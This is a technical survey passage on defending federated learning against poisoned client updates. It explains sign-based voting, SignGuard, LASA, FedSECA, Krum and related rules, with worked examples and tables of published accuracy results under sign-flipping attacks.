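The guarantees for majority voting assume that an honest client is more likely to be right than wrong about the sign. Label skew can break this assumption even without an attack. If client e's second coordinate were −8 instead of −1, the honest mean for that coordinate would be −0.6, but the honest clients would still vote 4 to 1 for a positive step.

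Repeating such a vote every round can permanently keep the model from the best solution. The 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues gives an example with one parameter x and three honest clients, whose losses are (x − 1)²/2, (x − 2)²/2 and (x − 10)²/2. The average loss is lowest at the mean of 1, 2 and 10, which is 4.33. Whenever x is above 2, the first two clients vote to lower it and outvote the third. Whenever x is below 2, the last two vote to raise it and outvote the first. The model therefore oscillates around 2, the median, where the average loss is 10.8, compared with 8.1 at the mean. Running more rounds or using a smaller step does not bring the model to the mean.

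signSGD-FD has the same problem and may treat an honest minority as attackers. In the original running example without attackers, client e votes with the others on the first coordinate and against them on the second. If this happens every round, e disagrees with the result half the time during the initial phase, so its weight falls to zero. Once the server estimates reliability separately for each coordinate, e's weight on the second becomes negative, and the server counts its honest negative vote as positive. Park and Lee's experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they used IID data.

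RSA can avoid the median if λ is large enough. In the three-client example, each client pulls the server's model towards its own optimum with a force equal to the distance between them, capped at λ. Ignoring the regularisation term, the forces balance at 2 when λ = 1, at 3 when λ = 3, and at the correct value of 4.33 when λ is at least 5.67. Raising λ therefore moves the result from the median towards the mean, but it also lets each attacker pull harder.

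Another remedy is to add random noise to each gradient before taking its sign. At x = 3, the gradients are 2, 1 and −7, and without noise the vote always lowers x. With normal noise of standard deviation 10, the third client votes to raise x 76% of the time, while the other two each vote either way about equally often. The vote then raises x 57% of the time, so the model drifts in the right direction. At x = 4.33, the vote is almost equally likely to raise or lower x.

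Chen and colleagues proved that the gap between the expected median and the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/b as the noise level b grows. Full convergence requires b to grow with the number of rounds, though they expect a constant level to be enough for most neural networks. They tested the effect of noise on MNIST with ten clients that each held images of only one or two digits. Without noise, the model had very poor accuracy even on its training data, and noise improved both training and test accuracy. Computing each gradient on a random sample of the client's data, which also adds noise, helped in a smaller test.

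Clients can also vote at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of the gradient. For example, a client with gradient g could vote positive with probability ½ + g/(2b), where b is at least as large as any gradient. Its expected vote is g/b, so the expected margin is proportional to the mean gradient. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* analyses a rule of this type and proves that the remaining error vanishes as the number of clients grows. *Communication Efficient Federated Learning with Energy Awareness over Wireless Networks* (2020) also proposes a stochastic vote for skewed data, in which the server breaks ties at random.

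Both forms of randomness make honest votes less decisive, while attackers can still vote with certainty. Chen and colleagues warned that noise may therefore make the vote easier to attack. Suppose a large group of honest clients has the same mix of gradients as the three-client example at x = 3 and randomizes its votes with b = 10. Honest votes then average only 0.13 in the correct direction. Colluding attackers who all vote the other way win on average once they make up more than about 12% of voters.

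## Filtering and weighting full updates by their signs

A majority vote discards the size of every value, so it moves all parameters by the same amount. If clients send full updates, the server can keep the sizes and use the signs only to decide what to average. SignGuard uses signs to remove whole clients, while FedSECA uses them to weight the clients and then choose a direction for each parameter.

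### How SignGuard works

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents SignGuard, which was designed largely in response to "A Little Is Enough", the attack that shifts every coordinate by z standard deviations. Distance is a poor way to detect this attack. In the running example, the malicious update for z = 1 was (4.37, −0.18), which lies 1.17 from the honest mean, while honest client e lies 1.80 from it. The malicious update also has a higher cosine similarity with the mean, 0.98 compared with 0.94 for e. But the attack turns a positive coordinate negative wherever zσ exceeds the mean, which changes the proportions of positive and negative values.

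In each round, the server carries out four steps:

1. It finds the median length M of the updates and keeps those with lengths between 0.1M and 3M.
2. It picks 10% of the coordinates at random and computes each update's proportions of positive, zero and negative values on them.
3. It groups the updates by these three proportions, using mean-shift clustering, and keeps the largest group.
4. It takes the updates that passed both filters, shortens any that are longer than M to length M, and averages them.

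Mean-shift clustering repeatedly moves each point to the average of all points within a chosen radius. Points that end up in the same place form a group, so the server doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance. It also doesn't need to know f or keep records of individual clients. The lower length limit is loose because very short updates do little harm.

The table applies the filters to the running example with two attackers at s = 1, using both coordinates.

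| Client | Length | Positive | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.12 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| b | 5.39 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| c | 6.08 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| d | 5.10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| e | 5.10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Each attacker | 5.10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All seven updates pass the length filter. With a small enough radius, the clustering puts a to d in one group, the two attackers in another, and e on its own. The server averages a to d and returns (4.69, 1.18). Because this average excludes e as well as the attackers, its second coordinate is well above the honest mean of 0.8. The attackers still pass the length filter at s = 3 but not at s = 10. The sign filter removes them in both cases.

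SignGuard keeps the largest group of clients, which can consist of attackers even when most clients are honest. Attackers who send identical vectors always fall into the same group, while label skew can scatter the honest clients. If three of ten clients collude and the seven honest ones split into groups of two or fewer, SignGuard keeps only the attackers.

### When flipping leaves the proportions unchanged

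Reversing an update swaps its proportions of positive and negative values. An update with 60% positive values then has 40%, and the clustering can detect this change if the proportions for honest clients differ by much less than 20 percentage points. But if an update has equal numbers of positive and negative values, reversing it leaves the proportions unchanged. Client e's update, (5, −1), and its reverse, (−5, 1), both have one positive and one negative value.

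Xu and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where honest gradients had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative values. Against four more sophisticated attacks, including "A Little Is Enough", SignGuard kept at least 95% of the honest gradients and none of the malicious ones. Under sign flipping, it kept 69% of the honest gradients and 39% of the flipped ones.

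The proposed remedy includes random coordinate selection, but this can't help much in a large model. A random 10% sample of 11 million parameters contains 1.1 million values, and its share of positive values typically differs from the overall share by only about 0.05 percentage points.

SignGuard-Sim and SignGuard-Dist add a fourth feature, which measures how similar each update is to a "correct" one. SignGuard-Sim uses cosine similarity and SignGuard-Dist uses Euclidean distance. The server has no correct update, so it compares each update with all the others and takes the median similarity. Comparing each update with the previous round's aggregate instead takes less computation. In the running example, client d's median cosine similarity is 0.95 and each attacker's is −0.99.

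The next table shows how well the three versions filtered flipped gradients on CIFAR-10 when 10 of the 50 clients were attackers. The attackers' share after filtering can be calculated from the first two columns.

| Version | Honest gradients kept | Flipped gradients kept | Attackers' share after filtering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (FedAvg) | 100% | 100% | 20% | 79.63% |
| SignGuard | 69% | 39% | 12% | 88.61% |
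| SignGuard-Dist | 76% | 24% | 7% | 91.69% |
| SignGuard-Sim | 76% | 10% | 3% | 92.48% |

The cosine feature should also help against mean flipping when honest updates are too noisy for Krum. Suppose three of ten clients send −μ and σ is 2‖μ‖, which is above Krum's estimated threshold of 1.31‖μ‖. With many parameters and evenly spread noise, two honest updates have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, while an honest and a malicious update have about −0.45. The median similarity is then about 0.2 for each honest client and −0.45 for each attacker, which separates the clients into two groups, and the larger group is honest. The published tests did not cover this attack. In them, each attacker sent the negative of an honest gradient.

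Filtering by similarity can also fail, because a malicious update in the "A Little Is Enough" attack may look more typical than an honest one. Xu and colleagues found that the two extra features sometimes made SignGuard's decisions worse, so they left both out of the default version.

### SignGuard's results

In 2021, Xu and colleagues, who designed SignGuard, ran tests with 50 clients, ten of them attackers, using IID data and a sign flip without scaling (s = 1). They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a recurrent network on AG-News (news articles in four topics). Each figure is the highest test accuracy reached during training, in per cent.

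| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 99.23 | 89.51 | 93.16 | 89.36 |
| FedAvg | 98.42 | 86.68 | 79.63 | 84.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 98.44 | 87.45 | 85.54 | 84.84 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.73 | 82.52 | 70.75 | 81.10 |
| Geometric median | 74.78 | 70.65 | 67.82 | 81.64 |
| Multi-Krum | 98.82 | 87.59 | 92.36 | 87.42 |
| Bulyan | 98.81 | 87.52 | 90.12 | 86.55 |
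| DnC | 98.73 | 87.58 | 84.76 | 86.30 |
| SignGuard | 99.13 | 88.69 | 88.61 | 86.53 |
| SignGuard-Sim | 99.06 | 89.08 | 92.48 | 86.76 |
| SignGuard-Dist | 98.86 | 89.21 | 91.69 | 87.30 |

DnC ("divide and conquer") finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those farthest out along it.

The attack was mild. When 20% of clients are attackers and s = 1, the FedAvg formula gives an average that is 0.6 times the honest mean. Undefended FedAvg lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST and less than three on Fashion-MNIST, and it did better than both medians on all four datasets. The attack explains little of the medians' weakness on CIFAR-10, since even without an attack the coordinate-wise median reached only 74.18% and the geometric median 65.62%.

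SignGuard's advantage over Multi-Krum is small here. The best SignGuard version leads by 1.62 points on Fashion-MNIST, but the two differ by only about 0.3 points or less on the other three datasets, and Multi-Krum is slightly ahead on AG-News. Plain SignGuard trails Multi-Krum by almost four points on CIFAR-10. However, Xu and colleagues gave the competing rules the true number of attackers, which SignGuard doesn't need.

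The case for SignGuard rests more on other attacks. Under "A Little Is Enough" on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum fell to 42.58% while SignGuard reached 92.93%.

A separate CIFAR-10 experiment tested SignGuard-Sim against scaled sign flipping, with parts of the rule switched on and off. The attackers scaled their flipped updates by s = 3, the upper length limit, or by s = 100 when the server neither filtered updates by length nor shortened them.

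| Active parts | Accuracy under scaled flipping |
|---|---|
| Length filter | 44.48% |
| Clustering | 25.29% |
| Shortening to length M | 54.29% |
| Length filter and clustering | 92.43% |
| Clustering and shortening | 93.02% |
| All three | 93.16% |

Clustering alone failed because the few attackers it missed could send very long updates. If attackers make up 3% of the clients that pass the filter, as in the unscaled test, then at s = 100 the average is about −2 times the honest mean. Shortening those updates to length M removes that advantage, although they still point in the wrong direction.

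Xu and colleagues also varied the attacker share from 10% to 40%, and SignGuard-Sim lost only a little accuracy. SignGuard stayed close to the attack-free baseline when the attackers switched methods at random every epoch. In tests with skewed data, the server distributed between 30% and 80% of the examples at random and gave each client two single-class blocks from the rest. In these settings, SignGuard-Sim worked well under the attacks tested, but DnC also handled sign flipping well.

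The convergence proof assumes that only a limited share of attackers gets through the filter and that the resulting error is bounded, so it does not establish that the filter catches flipped updates. Even a perfect filter leaves an error under label skew, because removing the attackers also removes what their data would have contributed. The square of that error is at most (δ/(1 − δ))² times the squared difference between a client's gradient and the overall gradient, where δ is the fraction of clients that are attackers. The multiplier is 1/16 with 20% attackers and 4/9 with 40%.

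Yue and colleagues independently tested SignGuard on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and UCI-HAR, a dataset of activity recordings from 30 people, using 30 clients and non-IID data over 100 rounds. They concluded that SignGuard does not necessarily outperform Krum under sign flipping, even though SignGuard combines sign analysis, length limits and clustering. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result in which Multi-Krum did better than plain SignGuard.

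### Checking each layer separately

An update can have equal shares of positive and negative values overall but unequal shares within its layers. If one layer has 60% positive values and another of the same size has 40%, flipping the signs changes each layer's positive share by 20 percentage points but leaves the overall share at 50%. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) proposes LASA, a filter that examines each layer separately. The paper argues that filters such as SignGuard overlook differences between layers and that clustering works less well on non-IID data.

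LASA keeps the largest values in each client's update and sets the rest to zero. For every layer, it then computes the norm of the remaining values and the share of them that are positive. It drops a client's layer if either measure is more than a fixed number of standard deviations from the median across clients. The server averages the layers that remain, so a client can contribute some layers and not others.

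The choice of limit matters because the standard deviation also includes the attackers' values. Suppose all honest clients have the same share of positive values in a layer, and a fraction δ of clients are attackers who flip the signs. The attackers' share is then 1/√(δ(1 − δ)) standard deviations from the median, or 2.5 with 20% attackers and 2.2 with 30%, regardless of how far apart the honest and flipped shares are. Variation among the honest clients generally reduces this distance, so a limit of 3 could let all the flipped layers through. The filter still cannot detect flipping in a layer with equal proportions of positive and negative values.

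*TinyGuard*, from 2026, uses statistical "fingerprints" of updates to detect attackers. With 20% of clients flipping signs, it reached 95.3% on MNIST, compared with 94.9% for the trimmed mean and 68.6% for Krum. On Fashion-MNIST it reached 78.3%, compared with 78.7% for the trimmed mean, 30.7% for Krum and 82.4% for FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually similar.

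### How FedSECA weights votes

SignGuard counts positive and negative values but ignores where they occur. *FedSECA* compares signs coordinate by coordinate, so it can distinguish (5, −1) from (−5, 1). The *sign concordance* of two updates is the number of coordinates on which their signs agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by d:

ω(uᵢ, uⱼ) = (1/d) Σ sign(uᵢ on coordinate k) · sign(uⱼ on coordinate k), over all d coordinates

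It ranges from −1 when all signs are opposite to 1 when all signs are identical. In this formula, a zero value counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.

For each client, the server counts how many updates have positive concordance with its update, including the update itself, and subtracts the number with negative concordance. Dividing by n gives the *concordance ratio*, and any negative result becomes zero:

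ρᵢ = max(0, (1/n) Σ sign(ω(uᵢ, uⱼ))), over all n updates

In the running example, client a has positive concordance with four clients (itself, b, c and d), zero concordance with e, and negative concordance with both attackers, so its ratio is (4 − 2)/7.

| Client | Positive concordance | Zero concordance | Negative concordance | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c or d | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2/7 |
| e | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1/7 |
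| Each attacker | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The server then takes a vote on each coordinate, weighting each client's vote by its ρ. The positive sign wins the first coordinate by 9/7 to 0 and the second by 8/7 to 1/7. The unweighted vote on the second coordinate was much closer, at 4 to 3.

This vote only determines the signs. To obtain the sizes, the server processes the updates in four steps:

1. It shortens any update longer than the median length to that length.
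2. On each coordinate, it reduces any value larger than the median size to that size and keeps its sign.
3. It keeps the 10% of values that were largest in each client's original update and sets the rest to zero.
4. On each coordinate, it averages the remaining values whose sign matches the winning sign.

In the example, the median length is 5.10 and the median sizes are 5 and 1. Step 3 is skipped because there are only two coordinates, and the result is (4.75, 0.96). At s = 3, the result becomes (4.80, 0.97). Increasing s beyond 3 doesn't change it because the server shortens the attackers' updates to the same length.

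An optional final step averages the result with the previous round's, which also lets the model keep updating if the honest clients disagree so much that every weight is zero.

### Why the weights stop colluding attackers

With many parameters, the concordance ratio can detect colluding attackers even when honest signs are only slightly reliable. In the previous section's example, 30 of 100 clients voted against the true sign, each honest vote was right with probability 0.6, and the unweighted vote was wrong about 97% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the concordance between two honest clients averages 0.04, while that between an honest client and an attacker averages −0.2. If signs vary independently across 11 million coordinates, the random error in each concordance is about 0.0003.

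Every honest client therefore gets a weight of (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4, and every attacker gets zero. The vote is then wrong 4.4% of the time, the same as if the server had removed the attackers. Unlike signSGD-FD, FedSECA does this in a single round, with no record of past votes.

The weights depend on honest clients agreeing with one another, which label skew can prevent. If client e's first coordinate were also negative, e would have the same signs as the attackers and get zero weight. The weights of a to d would also fall, from 2/7 to 1/7.

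An attacker can also keep its weight by reversing only part of its update. Every coordinate counts equally in the concordance, but step 3 keeps only the largest 10% of each client's values. Attackers could reverse only the largest 10% of the values in an honest average and still agree with the honest clients on most coordinates. They would then typically get the same weight as everyone else, making the vote on the most important parameters an ordinary majority vote. With 30% attackers, that vote would on average produce the wrong sign wherever fewer than about 71% of honest clients had the correct one. SignGuard has a similar weakness, since reversing equal numbers of positive and negative values leaves the proportion of each sign unchanged.

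Averaging only the values that agree also exaggerates weak signals. Suppose the honest values on a coordinate are normally distributed around zero. FedAvg would return a value near zero, but after the size limit in step 2, FedSECA's average is about 0.5σ in whichever direction wins. Adding more clients doesn't shrink this value. In the running example, leaving out e's negative value raises the second coordinate from 0.8 to 0.96.

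### FedSECA compared with ten other rules

*FedSECA* compared its method with ten other rules on three image datasets, each with two attackers. The attack closest to sign flipping was IPM, or mean flipping, with s at about 1.3. A small random variation in s kept the malicious updates from being identical.

| Dataset | Clients | Attackers' share | Data split | FedAvg's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
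| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 40% | Dirichlet, α = 1 | 0.08 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 29% | By region | 0.34 |
| FedISIC (skin lesions) | 6 | 33% | By hospital | 0.23 |

They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned pre-trained networks on the other two datasets. The FedAvg formula gives a positive factor for all three, but on CIFAR-10 the attack nearly cancels the honest mean.

They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. A perfect score is 1. A model that always predicts the same class gets about 0.02 if the score is averaged over ten equally common classes. The next table gives the average F1 score over the last five rounds under IPM, with the score without an attack in brackets.

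| Rule | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | FedISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.02 (0.88) | 0.90 (0.98) | 0.53 (0.77) |
| Krum | 0.02 (0.76) | 0.41 (0.54) | 0.06 (0.22) |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 0.50 (0.88) | 0.70 (0.97) | 0.29 (0.67) |
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 (0.89) | 0.58 (0.97) | 0.31 (0.72) |
| Huber loss | 0.72 (0.89) | 0.69 (0.97) | 0.29 (0.67) |
| Centred clipping | 0.62 (0.88) | 0.90 (0.98) | 0.53 (0.77) |
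| Clipping with random buckets | 0.02 (0.88) | 0.88 (0.98) | 0.53 (0.76) |
| Clipping with sequential buckets | 0.54 (0.88) | 0.88 (0.96) | 0.47 (0.72) |
| COPOD-DOS | 0.47 (0.87) | 0.22 (0.93) | 0.13 (0.49) |
| FL-Detector | 0.52 (0.88) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.24 (0.66) |
| TIES-Merging | 0.02 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.00 (0.75) |
| FedSECA | 0.82 (0.81) | 0.95 (0.97) | 0.46 (0.51) |

The Huber-loss rule treats nearby updates as an average would and distant ones as a geometric median would. The bucket methods group clients before combining their updates. COPOD-DOS gives outliers less weight, and FL-Detector looks for clients whose updates don't fit their past behaviour. TIES-Merging, which comes from research on combining trained models, takes an unweighted vote on each sign and averages the values that agree with the winning sign.

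FedSECA was the best rule under attack on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT. On FedISIC, undefended FedAvg scored higher under attack. The attack caused only a small part of FedSECA's shortfall, since FedSECA scored 0.51 even without attackers, compared with FedAvg's 0.77. The team suggests that FedSECA discards fine detail that the model needs to distinguish similar skin conditions.

Several competing rules ran with unfavourable settings. Krum needs at least seven clients to tolerate two attackers, and only the EuroSAT test had that many. With five clients, Krum scores each client by its distance to a single neighbour, so it almost always selects one of two nearly identical attackers. The trimmed mean cut 20% of the values from each end. With five, six or seven clients, that is one value per end, so it could remove only one of the two attackers when both were on the same side. Centred clipping used a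 radius of 100. Its scores matched FedAvg's to two decimal places on EuroSAT and FedISIC, with and without IPM, which suggests that it rarely clipped anything in those runs.

TIES-Merging is a more informative comparison because it also averages the values whose signs match the outcome of a vote. On CIFAR-10, the two attackers vote against the sign of the honest mean, so that sign wins only if all three honest clients vote for it. When honest signs are close to random, all three agree only about a quarter of the time. FedSECA avoids this problem if the honest clients have positive concordance with one another and negative concordance with the attackers. It then gives each honest client a weight of 1/5 and each attacker a weight of zero.

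The team also removed parts of FedSECA and repeated the CIFAR-10 test:

| Version | IPM | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full FedSECA | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Equal voting weights | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| No sign vote | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| No length or size limits | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| No sparsification (step 3) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| None of steps 1 to 3 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The weights provide nearly all the protection against IPM. Steps 1 to 3 don't help against this attack, and they account for the entire difference between FedSECA and FedAvg when no one attacks, but they do protect against other attacks. Removing sparsification lowered the score under "A Little Is Enough" from 0.72 to 0.02. Removing the length and size limits lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.03 under an attack that multiplied the honest mean by ten.

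In a test with 64 clients and IID CIFAR-10 data, FedSECA remained stable with 31 attackers and collapsed only when attackers were in the majority. In tests without attackers, the team also varied the number of clients. With five clients, FedSECA scored 87.2 and FedAvg 89.1, but with 200 clients, FedSECA scored 55.3 and FedAvg 48.1. The team attributes this to FedSECA filtering out noisy updates. Another possible reason is that averaging only agreeing values produces longer steps, which would help a model that is still far from fully trained after 50 rounds.

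The FedSECA paper describes SignGuard as a related clustering method but does not test it. The published scores don't show which is better under sign flipping, because SignGuard was tested with 20% attackers among 50 clients with IID data, while FedSECA was tested with 29% to 40% attackers among five to seven clients with non-IID data.

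## Results across datasets and attacker shares

Mazumdar, Rakesh and Samanta (August 2026) compared five aggregation rules on five datasets with five network architectures. Krum had the highest recorded accuracy under sign flipping, and the trimmed mean had the highest average accuracy without attackers, at 76.02%. They caution that they ran each combination with only one random seed and that their records of the attack settings are incomplete. A reader therefore can't tell whether Krum did best under an attack that barely slows FedAvg's training or under one that reverses it.

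Three studies of image classifiers and one of aircraft engines give more detail about their attacks. Krum and Multi-Krum rank near the top in some of these studies and near the bottom in others, and the trimmed mean ranges from almost undamaged to useless.

### Accuracy with more attackers

Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, trained a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, for 100 rounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet-18 for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10. They tested own-update flipping at s = 4 with 20 clients, four or eight of them attackers, the same numbers as in the RSA experiments. Four attackers stop FedAvg, and eight reverse it. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for data split with a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.5.

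| Rule | MNIST, 20% attackers | MNIST, 40% | Fashion-MNIST, 20% | Fashion-MNIST, 40% | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 99 | 97 | 88 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| Trimmed mean | 99 | 97 | 88 | 83 | 84 | 64 |
| Geometric median | 99 | 97 | 88 | 85 | 86 | 78 |
| Multi-Krum | 99 | 99 | 89 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Bayesian rule | 99 | 99 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 88 |

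They also ran every test with α = 1.0, which they call IID although it still gives clients noticeably different class mixes. The results were almost the same. The largest change was on CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers, where the geometric median scored 74% instead of 78%.

The robust rules reach similar accuracy on MNIST, even with eight attackers. On CIFAR-10, doubling the number of attackers lowered the accuracy of both coordinate-wise rules by at least 20 points. The earlier formula for own-update flipping suggests that slower training explains the drop. On parameters where noise dominates, the median keeps about 71% of the honest mean with four attackers but only 29% with eight. The model still moves in the right direction, but much more slowly, which matters more on a harder dataset.

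Multi-Krum had an advantage because it was set with the true number of attackers, so it kept exactly 16 updates in the first case and 12 in the second. The trimmed mean had the same advantage, since it cut exactly the attackers' share from each end. Karakulev and colleagues report that with 40% attackers, Multi-Krum and their own rule came within 1% of the accuracy reached without attackers. On CIFAR-10 the gap is probably closer to three points, because the median reached 91% in the same set-up when attackers only flipped labels.

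In a third test, up to nine clients attacked, but only in some rounds. The median, trimmed mean and geometric median all recovered to 88% on CIFAR-10, evidently because the model improved again during the honest rounds in between. A test labelled "45% attackers" can therefore be milder than one labelled "40% attackers", in which eight clients attack in every round.

The Bayesian rule doesn't need f. The server averages the updates and measures how far each one lies from the average, relative to the typical distance. It converts that distance into an estimated probability that the client is honest, uses the probabilities as weights in a new average, and repeats. It estimates the attackers' share as one minus the average weight. The published pseudocode starts every weight at exactly 1, and the update formula then leaves them all at 1, so an implementation has to start them slightly lower.

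Karakulev and colleagues proved a guarantee for an idealised version of the rule. Given n clients, f of them attackers, this version searches all groups of n − f clients for the most tightly packed one. Its error measure κ is 4(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which is 7 when three of ten clients are attackers, compared with the 10.5 that *Fixing by Mixing* proved for Krum. The idealised version must be given f, and the practical rule only approximates its search.

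An earlier set of experiments produced a different ranking. *Fed-Credit* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2024) used ten clients, of which one, two or three returned a model with the sign of every weight reversed. The clients trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 100 rounds. These are the percentage accuracies on the paper's Dirichlet-skewed split.

| Rule | No attackers | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
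|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 96.43 | 67.26 | 52.29 | 21.08 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.12 | 95.26 | 64.41 | 27.18 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.52 | 95.02 | 95.84 | 94.78 |
| Geometric median | 96.23 | 95.85 | 95.57 | 93.61 |
| Krum | 85.30 | 76.50 | 81.41 | 82.65 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.08 | 93.18 | 93.26 | 92.95 |
| FLTrust | 72.26 | 67.86 | 71.58 | 70.09 |
| Fed-Credit | 96.18 | 95.75 | 95.90 | 95.48 |

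FLTrust weights each client by its similarity to an update that the server trains on its own clean data. It learned slowly here, with or without attackers. Without an attack, Krum was far less accurate than FedAvg, as in the FedReason experiments. Its accuracy fell by almost nine points with one attacker but rose as more joined. A model with reversed weights lies so far from the honest ones that Krum should reject it easily, so the swings probably reflect which honest clients Krum happened to select.

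Fed-Credit, the team's own rule, compares each client's model with the new global model, layer by layer, using cosine similarity. It averages these scores over past rounds, subtracts the lowest score from all of them, and weights clients by the result. After the first few rounds, the lowest-scoring client has almost no influence, even if every client is honest. On MNIST, this lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point compared with FedAvg.

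Reversed weights are easy to detect with this score. In the earlier example with a model of (20, −10) and an update of (5, 1), a client that flips its weights sends (−25, 9), which has a similarity of about −1 to an honest global model. A client that flips only its update sends (15, −11), which has a similarity of 0.96, while the honest clients all score above 0.99. This reduces the gap between attacker and honest clients from about 2 to about 0.04. In most real models, one round changes the weights by a smaller fraction, so the gap would be even narrower, and label skew could hide it. Fed-Credit's 95% is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary update flipping.

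### Expecting too few attackers

In the Fed-Credit tests, the trimmed mean did well against one attacker but collapsed against two. This suggests that the server cut only one value from each end in both cases. The published settings don't give the trimming share, but a simple calculation supports the guess.

When attackers send reversed weights, FedAvg multiplies the model's weights by 1 − 2δ each round, where δ is the attacker share. This multiplier is 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 with one, two or three attackers in ten clients, so the model shrinks every round. If the trimmed mean removes one value from each end, two attackers leave one reversed value and seven honest ones on a typical parameter, which gives a multiplier of (7 − 1)/8, or 0.75. Three attackers give (6 − 2)/8, or 0.5. Ranking the results by this multiplier also ranks them by accuracy.

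| Rule and number of attackers | Multiplier per round | MNIST, skewed | CIFAR-10, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, 1 | 1 | 95.26% | 68.94% |
| FedAvg, 1 | 0.8 | 67.26% | 37.99% |
| Trimmed mean, 2 | 0.75 | 64.41% | 25.64% |
| FedAvg, 2 | 0.6 | 52.29% | 10.00% |
| Trimmed mean, 3 | 0.5 | 27.18% | 10.00% |
| FedAvg, 3 | 0.4 | 21.08% | 10.00% |

Fed-Credit attributes the collapse to the trimmed mean's reliance on averaging, which it shares with FedAvg. This explanation holds only if reversed values survive the trimming, and a server that cut three values from each end would have removed them on most parameters. The trimmed mean had the same handicap in the FedSECA experiments.

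Multi-Krum has the same weakness, as the running example showed. If the server expects only four attackers in the 40% test above, it averages 16 updates, and even with all 12 honest clients among them the result is

(12 − 4 × 4) / 16 = −0.25

times the honest mean, so the model moves backwards.

Krum depends much less on f. The earlier threshold of σ = 1.31‖μ‖ for three colluding attackers among ten clients at s = 1 applies when the server sets f = 3. If the server sets f to 2 or 1, the threshold rises slightly to 1.41‖μ‖, because each attacker's score then includes more distances to honest clients. Setting f too low therefore does no harm against this attack, though other attacks may exploit it more effectively.

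### Expecting too many

A server that overestimates the number of attackers, f, discards honest clients, and the loss can be large when client data differ. Otmani and colleagues showed this with 20 clients that each held only three of MNIST's ten digits. Between four and ten of the clients reversed their model weights. The researchers tested two versions of Multi-Krum, one given the true number of attackers and one that always assumed half the clients were malicious. They ran each setting 20 times, with 100 rounds per run.

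With 40% attackers, the informed version had about the same loss as FedAvg without an attack. The version that assumed 50% attackers still learned, but had a notably higher loss. Surprisingly, it was less accurate with 20% attackers than with 40%.

Otmani and colleagues trace this to the digits 0, 1 and 2. In the 20% case, the attackers held half of the examples of those digits. The other clients that held those digits had models unlike the rest, so Multi-Krum never selected them and the global model had no data for learning those digits.

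Setting f too high adds to the problem, because the server then discards more honest updates when fewer clients attack. If it expects ten attackers among 20 clients and averages ten updates, it must discard at least six of the 16 honest updates when only four clients attack. When eight attack, it can average ten of the 12 honest updates and discard only two. Assuming ten attackers also violates Krum's condition, which allows at most eight among 20 clients.

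Even an ideal robust rule can have some error when every client is honest. Suppose ten honest clients send values for one parameter, seven of them 0 and three of them 1. A server that guards against three attackers must allow for the three clients that sent 1 being malicious. The other seven values have no variance, so any rule whose error is limited by the honest variance has to return 0. The true mean is 0.3, so the squared error is 0.09. The variance of the ten values is 0.21, and the ratio of squared error to variance is 3/7, the minimum that Chen, Zhang and Huang proved.

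Krum's known guarantee also weakens as the assumed number of attackers, f, grows. With ten clients, the formula in *Fixing by Mixing* gives a κ of 6.75 for one attacker and 18 for four. These values are upper bounds, so they don't predict the loss in any particular run.

Many experimenters avoid the problem of not knowing the number of attackers, f, by giving each rule the correct value. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for detecting network intrusions at ten oilfield sites, uses a more realistic comparison. In the attack runs, two or three sites send −4 times their update, but the server sets the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum for three attackers in every scenario, including runs with none. In those clean runs, the trimmed mean discards six of the ten values for each parameter, so its accuracy reflects the effect of not knowing f.

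Another option is to estimate f during training. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) proposes ArKrum, a version of Krum that does this. To test the value of adapting, Karakulev and colleagues varied the attackers' share on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 40%, while Multi-Krum always kept 12 of 20 updates and the trimmed mean always cut 40% from each end. Their Bayesian rule matched FedAvg when nobody attacked and stayed accurate across the whole range.

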